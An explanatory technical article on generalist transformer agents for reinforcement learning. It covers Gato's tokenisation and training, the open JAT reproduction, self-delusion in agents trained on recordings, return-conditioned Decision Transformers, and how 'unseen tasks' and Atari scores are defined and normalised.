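# Generalist sequence-model agents in reinforcement learning, from Gato to pretrained Atari transformers, and how they adapt to unseen tasks

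## What a generalist sequence agent is, and what counts as an unseen task

A generalist agent is one neural network that performs many different tasks with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. Since 2022 researchers have built such agents by training transformers, the kind of network used in large language models, on recorded play from video games, simulators and robots. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a transformer trained on 604 tasks, from Atari games to stacking blocks with a real robot arm. *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) describes a narrower model from Google that plays 41 Atari games.

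A generalist agent is meant to handle new tasks as well as the games in its training set. Reed and colleagues hypothesised that such an agent would need little extra data to succeed at them. The literature makes this hard to judge because "new task" and "adapt" each cover several different things. Some definitions also settle the question in advance. For example, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes adaptation to new situations in the definition of a generalist agent. Under the plainer definition, one network with one set of weights used for many tasks, adaptation still has to be measured.

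### Breakout as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. Much of the research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that emulates the Atari 2600 games console. In Breakout, one of the Atari games, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the agent receives an observation at every time step, an image of 210 by 160 pixels, and picks an action. The joystick and button allow 18 combinations, of which four matter in Breakout: do nothing, serve the ball, move left and move right. The emulator then advances the game and returns the next image and a reward, which is the change in the score. Breaking a brick earns 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row, but most time steps bring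 no reward.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode (here, one game). Mnih and colleagues write it as

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ it is a plain sum. If three more bricks worth 1, 4 and 7 points will fall before the player loses the last ball, the return now is 12, and just after the first of them it is 11.

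A policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed so far. Earlier observations matter because a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so Mnih and colleagues fed their network the last four frames. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. The main difficulty is that rewards are delayed. The paddle movement that earns a point comes well before the brick breaks, and in some games thousands of steps separate an action from its consequences.

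### Why each game used to get its own network

The Deep Q-Network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues estimates the return that would follow each possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. They used the same architecture, learning algorithm and settings on seven Atari games and beat a human expert on three. But they trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for one game could not play another well, as Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play*. Such agents are specialists because, as Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) write in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not".

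Training one network on all the games at once is difficult, partly because the games compete for its limited capacity. More seriously, larger returns produce larger weight updates in the usual algorithms, and Atari scores have no common scale. Random play earns 1.7 points in Breakout and 10,780.5 in Crazy Climber, according to the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Unless the difference in scale is corrected, a network trained on both will mostly learn Crazy Climber.

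Mnih and colleagues had already dealt with the scale problem by clipping every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, which let them use one learning rate for all seven games. Clipping changes the goal somewhat, since a seven-point brick in Breakout then counts the same as a one-point brick. It also leaves differences in scale between games that reward the player constantly and games that do so rarely. Hessel and colleagues instead kept a running mean and standard deviation of each game's returns and used them to rescale that game's updates, so that all games affected the weights about equally.

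Each agent was trained on 57 Atari games and evaluated by its median score, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a reference human. An existing system, IMPALA, reached 59.7% with clipped rewards and 0.3% without clipping. Adding the rescaling raised these scores to 110.7% and 107.0%. So by 2018, one set of weights could play dozens of games at a respectable level, before anyone did it with a transformer trained on recordings. However, those agents learned by playing and were tested on the same games they trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would play an unseen game.

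### Recorded play as a sequence to predict

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. A transformer does this by letting each position in the sequence gather information from the earlier positions, with the content of the tokens deciding how much each one contributes. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole sequence of $n$ tokens:

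$$P_\theta(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training changes $\theta$ so that the tokens that really came next get higher probability. To produce text, a program samples one token from the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The context window, the number of tokens the network can read at once, limits how far back it can look.

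The tokens don't have to be words. If each Breakout frame is split into patches and each joystick move is assigned a number, a game becomes one long sequence of alternating observations and actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over the next action given what came before, and a next-token predictor outputs the same kind of distribution. A transformer that predicts the actions in recorded games is therefore already a policy. To use it, a program feeds in the current screen, samples an action, sends it to the emulator, and appends the new screen to the sequence.

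Training a network to predict recorded actions is behaviour cloning. Zhu gives the objective as

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(h_t,\, g,\, a_t)} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to step $t$, $g$ identifies the task, and $a_t$ is the action in the recording. Suppose the recorded player moved left and the network gave "left" a probability of 0.25. That step contributes $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$ to the sum. If training lifts the probability to 0.5, the contribution rises to −0.69. The score of the game appears nowhere in the formula.

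The recordings are offline data, meaning trajectories that other agents or people produced earlier and that the network learns from without playing. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that one or several policies may have produced them, and that nobody needs to know which. Data from many games can go into one training run without anyone running the games again, which is a large practical gain. Behaviour cloning also avoids the scale problem above, because it learns to predict joystick moves, which take the same form whether a game's rewards are in ones or in thousands.

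Zhu lists the main drawbacks of behavior cloning. A cloned policy can be no broader than its recordings. If they mix a player who chases the ball with one who lets it drop, the network learns a blend of the two. Small errors also compound, because a paddle slightly out of place leads to a screen that no recorded player faced, where the next prediction is worse. And the objective rewards agreement with the recordings, so it doesn't train the agent to outperform the players it copies. Later designs change the objective or add the return to the sequence to get around this last limit.

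### How new is a new task?

An agent can encounter something new in several ways, which differ greatly in how much of its training still applies. The table lists them for an agent trained on Breakout, roughly in order of distance from that training.

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Level, goal, rules, controls | The same wall, with different chance events |
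| Level | Goal, rules, controls | Another arrangement of bricks |
| Mode or goal | Most rules, controls | The variant of Breakout in which the ball ploughs straight through bricks |
| Game in the same suite | Screen format, joystick | Space Invaders |
| Body or action space | Possibly the goal | Breakout with controls the agent has never used |
| Suite | Nothing for certain | A simulated robot arm |

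Agents have failed when only the random seed was new. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same moves from the same start always produce the same game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that an algorithm can therefore reach a high score by memorizing a good run, without using the screen at all. To counter this, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action regardless of what the agent chooses next. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that outside Atari, too, trained policies often fail on seeds they did not train on.

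The word "seed" can mean different things. In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, the seed determines the whole level. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels and is scored on the full range the generator can produce, so an unseen seed is an unseen level of a known game.

"Unseen game" can also mean less than it seems to. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses the phrase "unseen games" in its subtitle. In its experiments, a model reads a game's source code and writes a small neural agent to play it. The test withholds about half of each game's levels, always including the last. The games are unseen in that they had never been published, so the model that writes the agent could not have encountered them in training. But that model has the rules when it writes the agent, so by the table above this is a test on new levels. The paper leaves games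 the model was never told about to future work.

A new goal in a familiar world is a step further from the training tasks. Machado and colleagues added game modes to the Atari suite, which makes it possible to train on one variant of a game and test on another. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent that acts in 3D virtual worlds, scores held-out tasks in training environments separately from tasks in entirely new environments, and treats the latter as the more extreme test. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, criticizes other studies for claiming generality at different levels of granularity, which leaves readers unsure what those studies have shown.

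Even within one suite, some new games are closer to the training games than others. Space Invaders is more familiar to an agent trained on Demon Attack, where the player also shoots upwards at descending enemies, than to one trained only on Pong. Some robotics work now grades unseen tasks by how much they differ from training tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) splits them into those that resemble training tasks and those with no similar objects or motions. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) separates new instances of familiar tasks, new combinations of known parts, and a family of packaging tasks excluded from training. Atari studies could do the same by naming the training game closest to each test game.

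A new body or action space is a different problem, and much of the theory sets it aside. Kirk and colleagues assume a fixed action space in their formal account of generalisation. Zhu does the same for simplicity, but notes that one could add a variable for the body. A network with 18 outputs, one per joystick move, has no output for a 19th. Moving to a new suite can change the controls, the form of the observations, the dynamics and the feedback at once. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that more recordings, or more goals under fixed rules, will not prepare an agent for such changes, and that it needs to train across worlds with different rules. Theirs is a position paper, so it supports this claim with reasoning, not measurements.

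Researchers have used "unseen" for every row of the table, so a success rate on "unseen tasks" means little unless the reader knows which row applies.

### Three routes to a new task

There are three ways an agent trained only on other Atari games might come to play Breakout well. They differ in what the agent is given and whether its weights change.

In the zero-shot case, the agent plays Breakout with frozen weights and has no demonstrations or earlier games of Breakout to draw on. Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot this way, ruling out any training in, or data from, the test environments, but they let the policy read the history of the current episode. An agent that works out during its first game which action moves the paddle left therefore still counts as zero-shot.

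In-context adaptation also leaves the weights frozen, but the agent's input now includes evidence about Breakout from outside the current game, such as a demonstration by a good player or the agent's own earlier attempts. The policy is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation, $C_t$ is the context and $\theta$ does not change. Everything the agent learns about Breakout is stored in $C_t$, so clearing the context erases it. Moeini and colleagues call the sign of this adaptation "in-context improvement", meaning that performance should rise as the context accumulates more information about the task.

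That sign matters because nearly every sequence model reads some kind of context. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) insist that the context must contain evidence that changes later decisions in a way that helps with the task, so conditioning on a prompt is not enough. Gato shows why this rule is useful. By default it reads a successful demonstration before it acts, but on its training tasks the demonstration may only identify which of several similar tasks it is facing. Recognising a familiar task this way is useful but requires much less than learning a new one.

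Fine-tuning changes the weights. The agent gets Breakout data, either from recordings or by playing, and gradient updates adjust $\theta$ as in the original training. This takes more computation than reading a context, but the result isn't limited by what fits in the context window. A good score alone is weaker evidence that pretraining helped than it is with the other methods, because a network that starts from random weights can also learn Breakout with enough data, as DQN showed. Measuring what pretraining contributes requires a comparison with a network trained from scratch on the same amount of Breakout data.

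### Putting games on one scale

Comparing any of these routes across games requires a common unit. The usual one is the human-normalised score, which *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

with the raw game scores of the agent, a random player and a reference human on the right-hand side. For Breakout the references are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent that averages 16.1 points gets $(16.1 - 1.7)/(30.5 - 1.7) = 0.5$, or 50%. Sources disagree on how to describe the human. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, speak of an average human, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses reference scores from professional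 game testers and calls the result an expert score.

The formula produces very high percentages when the human and random scores are close. In Breakout they differ by only 28.8 points, so an agent that scores 400 gets 1,383%. A few games like this can dominate an average, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that regularly do. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and all training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

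Four of DQN's raw scores, from the tables in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference:

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,620.0 | 20% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 978.0 | 57% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 4,280.4 | 781% |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 4,359.0 | 50% |

The agent loses to the human in three of the four games, but its plain mean of 227% makes it look far better than the human. The interquartile mean drops Alien and Assault and averages the other two scores, giving 53%. With only four scores this equals the median, but over a full suite the two differ. Agarwal and colleagues note that an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median, whereas the interquartile mean would fall sharply.

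## How Gato turns hundreds of tasks into one token sequence

DeepMind's Gato can process Atari screens, joint angles and captions with one network because Reed and colleagues converted them all into token sequences. The conversion also limits how much of a new task it can process at once.

### From raw data to tokens

Gato tokenises each type of data differently. A standard tokeniser splits text into subwords from a vocabulary of 32,000, each represented by an integer from 0 to 31,999. Discrete values, such as Atari button presses, are already integers and stay between 0 and 1,023. The two ranges overlap, so the number 4 can stand for a button press or a subword, and the network must use the rest of the sequence to distinguish them.

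Gato splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and arranges them in reading order. It scales each pixel value to between −1 and 1, then divides it by 4, the square root of the patch's width. A small image network turns each patch into a vector of the same length as the vectors for other tokens, without first assigning the patch a number from a vocabulary.

Continuous values, such as joint angles, need more work because their ranges differ so much from task to task. Gato first squeezes them with a logarithm, a method from audio compression called mu-law encoding:

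$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(|x|\mu + 1)}{\log(M\mu + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\; M = 256$$

This logarithmic scaling maps values between −256 and 256 onto the range from −1 to 1. Gato then divides that range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number, so that no value shares a token number with text. The logarithm gives small values much finer resolution, with a bin covering about 0.0002 units near zero and about 4 units near 200. Continuous actions already lie between −1 and 1 in all of Gato's tasks, so Gato bins them without taking the logarithm.

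Within a timestep, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. Timesteps are in chronological order. Each token has a learned vector for its position within the timestep, and each image patch has a second one for its position in the image.

Take a robot arm with a camera, two joint readings and two motors. The appendix to Gato's paper uses an image 80 pixels wide and 64 high as its example, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 patches. If the joints read 2.5 and −0.1 and the recorded motor commands are 0.3 and −0.4, the timestep looks like this:

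| Position | Content | Value after scaling | Entry in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Camera image | Pixels between −0.25 and 0.25 | 20 patch vectors |
| 21 | First joint, 2.5 | 0.544 | 32,790 |
| 22 | Second joint, −0.1 | −0.236 | 32,391 |
| 23 | Separator | – | Fixed marker |
| 24 | First motor, 0.3 | 0.3 | 32,665 |
| 25 | Second motor, −0.4 | −0.4 | 32,307 |

The context window holds 1,024 tokens, nearly all of them used for images. That is enough for 40 such timesteps, or two seconds of experience for a robot that acts 20 times a second. A Breakout timestep with an image of the same size takes 22 tokens (20 patches, a separator and one joystick move), so the window holds 46 of them.

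To act, Gato samples the tokens of an action one at a time, so the second motor command can depend on the first.

### A loss on actions and text only

Gato trains on the usual next-token objective with one addition, a mask $m$ that switches some of the predictions off:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \ln P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is token $i$ of a training sequence with $n$ tokens, and the training program adds up the losses of all the sequences in a batch. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. In the robot example, only the last two of the 25 tokens count towards the loss. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the timestep adds 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30 to the loss. For control tasks, training on this loss is plain behaviour cloning.

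Gato is trained to predict only actions and text, so it gets no direct training signal about what happens next in a game. Images and joint readings shape the weights only as far as they help with those predictions. The loss also treats neighbouring bins as unrelated labels, so if the recorded value is in bin 665, putting probability on bin 666 does not reduce the loss. But separate bins let the network assign probability to two very different motor commands, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, without averaging them into one that hits it.

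### The recordings and the training run

Gato was trained on 596 control tasks, totaling about 1.5 trillion tokens, and eight datasets of text and images. The control tasks include 254 in DeepMind Lab (3D mazes and similar worlds), 51 standard Atari games, 46 levels of BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions), 45 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and block stacking on a real robot arm.

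Most of the simulated recordings come from specialist agents, each trained on one task with reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues recorded these agents during training, so the raw data includes a lot of bad play. They kept only episodes whose return was at least 80% of the expert return, defined as the best average return the source agent sustained over a long run of episodes. Reward therefore affects Gato's training only by determining which episodes it learns to copy. The filter also depends on someone having already trained a good agent for every task.

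Gato's training data is spread very unevenly across tasks. Two collections of simulated bodies with randomised proportions supply roughly 70% of the control tokens, while Atari supplies about 0.1%. Reed and colleagues compensated by adjusting how often each dataset is sampled, so that Atari makes up about a fifth of the training sequences and all control tasks together about 85%.

The main model has 1.18 billion parameters in 24 layers. It trained for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which took about four days. That is about 520 billion tokens, roughly a third as many as the control data contains. By the same arithmetic, Gato went through its recordings of the 51 standard Atari games roughly 40 times. Reed and colleagues kept the model this small so that it could control the physical robot in real time.

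### Prompts, and why the agent can mistake the task

All Meta-World tasks use the same simulated arm, observation format and controls, so an agent may not be able to tell from the first timestep which task to perform. Gato gets no task label. Instead, Reed and colleagues started 25% of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another episode of the same task by the same source agent. Half of these prompts come from the end of the episode, where the finished state often shows the goal, and the rest from random points. At test time, the prompt is by default the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

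An agent without a prompt has difficulty working out the task as it goes along, because a sequence model treats its own actions as if an expert had chosen them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors self-delusions and illustrate them with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of this expert, but not told where the prize is, correctly learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although half the time it will find the frog.

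The mistake has a precise form. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact about the task (in this passage it does not stand for the network's weights), $a$ the action and $o$ what follows. After watching an expert, the right update is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor is there because an informed expert's choice reveals something about $\theta$. When the agent makes the choice without knowing $\theta$, its choice reveals nothing and that factor has to go:

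$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action as an intervention, meaning that the agent imposed it on the world. A model trained only to continue expert recordings computes the first expression in both cases.

Ortega and colleagues also work through an example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being best should fall from 20% to about 8%. Instead it rises to 33%, because the model also treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knows. This multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best by six, while the loss only divides them by three, so each losing try doubles the odds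 for the machine that lost.

In simulation, two of the three runs that made this error settled on a wrong machine. One of those two played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. All three runs that treated past actions as interventions moved towards the best machine. These six runs are only an illustration, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

In Meta-World, the same error would start with an ambiguous first movement. Suppose the arm should open a drawer, but Gato samples a movement towards a window. In later predictions, that movement then counts as evidence that the task is to open the window. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this risk and use demonstrations in ambiguous tasks partly to reduce it, since a demonstration identifies the task before the agent acts. Demonstrations are hardly needed for this purpose in Atari, because the screen shows which game is being played.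 Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the problem to be negligible where observations reveal the task.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix self-delusion. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, point out that the model already predicts its training data correctly, so a larger model would learn the same wrong inference. They trained a small transformer on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Part of the code changes from game to game, and only the experts know that part. Because the lock always opens for an expert once the last switches have been flipped, the model learned to predict that it would open then, even when the model had only guessed the code.

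Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of padlocks the model opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because further training couldn't supply the missing code.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy: the agent acts, and an expert who knows the task then shows what the right action would have been. This requires an expert to be available during training. The method fails with recordings alone because once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording belongs to a different history. They describe learning such a policy purely from recordings as an open problem.

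This matters for unseen tasks because an agent that adapts by trial and error has to learn from the effects of its actions and ignore the fact that it chose them, and Gato's training doesn't teach that distinction. Reed and colleagues had hoped that demonstrations in the prompt would at least let Gato learn new tasks, but too little of a demonstration fits into 1,024 tokens.

### Scores on the training tasks

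Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scaled the results so that random play is 0% and the expert is 100%. They report that Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, including 44 of 45 in Meta-World and 21 of 30 in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. On BabyAI's hardest level it scored 75%, compared with 77% and 90% for two published agents, each trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations.

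On the real robot, Gato stacked blocks of shapes that were not in its training data with a success rate of 50.2%, compared with 49% for a specialist trained only for stacking. In the previous section's terms, stacking these shapes is a new level of a known task, and Gato's training on many other tasks did not hurt its performance there.

Gato did much worse on Atari, reaching the human score in 23 of the 51 games. Reed and colleagues then trained a model of the same design and size on Atari recordings alone, and it beat the human score in 44. In the other seven games, the agents that supplied the recordings played below human level. The tokens, loss and recordings are therefore good enough for human-level play wherever the recordings contain it, but Gato still falls short in 21 of those 44 games.

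The likely explanation is that hundreds of other tasks take up capacity that the Atari-only model can use for Atari. A comparison of models with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters supports this. After the same number of training tokens, the larger models scored higher on the training tasks, averaged over all domains. A lack of Atari data is less likely to be the cause, because Gato was trained on its Atari recordings dozens of times.

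But the comparison between Gato and the Atari-only model doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. Only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences came from Atari, so the Atari-only model also had more of its updates devoted to these games. Updates for one task may also undo progress on another, which is a different problem from limited capacity. Separating these explanations would take a series of models with the same amount of Atari training but different network sizes and numbers of other tasks, which Reed and colleagues don't report.

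Hessel and colleagues had shown that an agent can play dozens of games without a billion parameters. A 79-million-parameter version of Gato, trained only on Meta-World, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts across the benchmark's 50 tasks. So adding unrelated tasks to a network of fixed size worsens its performance on the old ones. To study whether the added tasks help with a new one, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned on four tasks they had held out.

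### An open reproduction

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Gato's approach with open weights, data and code in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. Their model, JAT, is about a sixth of Gato's size and trained for nine days on eight graphics cards. It learned from text, captioned images and recordings of 157 control tasks: 57 Atari games, 39 BabyAI levels, 50 Meta-World tasks and 11 simulated bodies from the physics simulator MuJoCo.

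JAT uses far fewer tokens per timestep than Gato. An image network compresses the whole screen, resized to 84 by 84 pixels, into one vector. Continuous readings are padded to a common length and passed through a single linear layer, without being divided into bins. Every timestep then takes two entries, one for the observation together with the latest reward and one for the action. The Breakout timestep above takes 22 tokens, so a window of the same length would hold 11 times as many timesteps in JAT. Gallouédec and colleagues report a gain over Gato of 19 times for Atari and more than 25 times for Meta-World. The Atari figure implies larger images than in the Breakout example. The drawback of JAT's approach is that a single vector must encode everything on the screen, including a ball a few pixels wide.

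JAT also predicts the next observation, which Gato's mask rules out. The idea is that a network which has to predict the next screen must learn how the game works, and that this could help it choose actions. It could equally be a distraction. Gallouédec and colleagues tested this with a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} + (1 - \kappa)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

On six tasks, including Pong and Freeway, the agent scored 94.5% of the expert level when trained only to predict actions ($\kappa = 0$). Adding observation prediction with $\kappa = 0.005$ raised the score to 99.1%, but $\kappa = 0.5$ hurt performance. The gain at $\kappa = 0.005$ exceeds the reported uncertainty of about one point, but the agent was already close to the expert overall, so these results are weak evidence of how much observation prediction helps on harder tasks. The test also included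 no unseen tasks.

The next table gives scores on the training tasks as percentages of the expert level. The last two columns show plain means, the form in which Gato's results are available.

| Domain | JAT, interquartile mean | JAT, mean | Gato, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 14.1 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| BabyAI | 99.0 | 86.2 | 93.2 |
| Meta-World | 65.5 | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| MuJoCo | 84.8 | 73.6 | – |

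Gallouédec and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison with Gato. The two teams used different experts and somewhat different sets of tasks, and the random baselines used to compute Gato's scores are unpublished. The Atari tie could reflect weaker experts on JAT's side. In Asterix, JAT's expert averages 3,700 points, while R2D2, a strong specialist from 2019, scored 999,153.

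Scaling scores by the expert's can also make an agent look better than it is. JAT gets 98% in Pitfall, where its expert averages −1.4 points and so collects practically nothing. In Breakout, JAT averages 8.8 points and its expert 703, so JAT scores 1% on the expert scale but 25% on the human scale. Over all 57 games, JAT's interquartile mean is 37.6% of the human level, and it beats the human in 21 games, close to Gato's 23 of 51.

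JAT uses no prompt, so it partly tests whether Gato needed one. Gallouédec and colleagues picked ten Meta-World tasks at random and compared separate agents for each task with two joint agents, one that saw rewards and one that didn't. Even without rewards or a prompt, the joint agent reached an interquartile mean of 97.6%, because an agent can usually identify the task from the objects' starting positions. The probability that adding rewards improved the result was only 51.8%, plus or minus 2.5 points, so rewards may typically have no benefit. The differences were larger in the ordinary mean because performance was very poor on a few ambiguous tasks.

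Ten tasks are easier to tell apart than fifty, though. In the full training run, JAT learned nothing on some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball, and Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it couldn't identify them. Self-delusion would cause such failures, but so would tasks being hard to imitate. The researchers left the question to later work.

JAT's weights are public, and Hugging Face's *Model Card for Jat* lists its training tasks, so researchers can check whether a task is new to the model before testing it. JAT has failed on tasks outside that list. Gallouédec and colleagues, who developed JAT, had written in 2024 that they knew of no work showing that a generalist agent transfers skills from one domain to another.

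## Training a transformer on recorded Atari games of mixed quality

Gato's filter keeps only episodes close to expert level, which would discard most recorded play. The recordings of an agent learning Breakout from scratch range from random paddle movements to competent play, and a network that clones all of them will play somewhere in between. The alternative is to label each step with how well the game went from there, train on everything, and then prompt the network with a label that indicates good play.

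### Return conditioning

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this idea to transformers. Before each observation $o_t$ they insert $\hat R_t$, the undiscounted return from that step on:

$$\ldots,\ \hat R_t,\ o_t,\ a_t,\ \hat R_{t+1},\ o_{t+1},\ a_{t+1},\ \ldots$$

A recorded episode is already over, so a program can compute the return from every step. During play, future rewards are unknown, so the user picks a target return for the first step and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target in Breakout is 12 points and the agent breaks a one-point brick, the target becomes 11.

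The network still learns to predict the next recorded action, now with the return as an extra input. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a perfectly trained network of this kind does. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of recorded players who took action $a$ in situation $s$, then conditioning on a return $g$ gives

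$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

Conditioning on $g$ makes actions that were often followed by $g$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the ball is heading left and 30% of the recorded players moved left. Of these, 40% went on to collect 50 points, compared with 4% of the players who didn't move left. Plain cloning moves left 30% of the time. Conditioned on 50 points, the network moves left with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.028), or 81%.

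The target has to be a return that recorded players sometimes achieved, because otherwise $P_\beta(g \mid s)$ is zero and the formula is undefined. A trained network will still output some action, but *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that scores follow the target only up to about the best return in the data, and drop sharply beyond it. This makes the original design awkward to use for many games at once, because someone has to find a high but achievable target for each one, which Xu and Lee consider too laborious to scale.

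### Predicting the return before the action

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, let the model propose the target itself. They moved the return behind the observation and added the reward to the sequence:

$$\ldots,\ o^t_1, \ldots, o^t_M,\ \hat R^t,\ a^t,\ r^t,\ \ldots$$

Here $o^t_1$ to $o^t_M$ are the patches of the screen at step $t$. The model reads the screen, then predicts the return, the action given that return, and finally the reward. All three predictions count towards the loss. The model doesn't predict the next screen, because generating images would take much more capacity.

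Lee and colleagues cut each screen, a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, into 36 patches of 14 by 14. The return, action and reward bring the total to 39 tokens per frame, and the model reads four frames at a time, or 156 tokens. Four frames are too few to hold a demonstration or an earlier game, so this model can't adapt in context as Gato's designers had hoped theirs would.

The sequence represents each reward as −1, 0 or 1, and each return as a whole number from −20 to 100. The recorded rewards are clipped, so a return of 80 in Breakout means the player goes on to break about 80 more bricks, whatever row they are in.

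If the agent simply sampled from the predicted returns, it would get returns typical of the recordings and play accordingly. Lee and colleagues correct for this only when the agent acts, with a method they call expert action inference. They want the distribution of returns given that the play is expert. Writing $h$ for everything in the window up to the current screen, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, h) \propto P_\theta(R \mid h)\; P(\text{expert} \mid R, h)$$

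The first factor is the model's own prediction. Lee and colleagues don't train a network for the second. They assume that play is more likely to be expert the higher its return, with

$$P(\text{expert} \mid R, h) \propto \exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{low}} = -20$, $R_{\text{high}} = 100$ and $\kappa = 10$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each return gets the log-weight

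$$\log P_\theta(R \mid h) + 10 \cdot \frac{R + 20}{120}$$

The agent samples a return according to these weights and then samples an action from $P_\theta(a \mid R, h)$. It samples a new return at every step, so nobody has to set a target return or subtract rewards from it.

Suppose the model gives a return of 20 a probability of 0.5 and a return of 80 a probability of 0.01. Their log-weights are −0.69 + 3.33 = 2.64 and −4.61 + 8.33 = 3.73. The 60 extra points add 5 to the log-weight, which outweighs the lower probability, so the agent aims for 80 about three times as often as for 20. If the probability of 80 were only 0.0001, its log-weight would be −0.88 and the agent would hardly ever choose it. The constant $\kappa$ controls how improbable a high return can be before the agent stops aiming for it.

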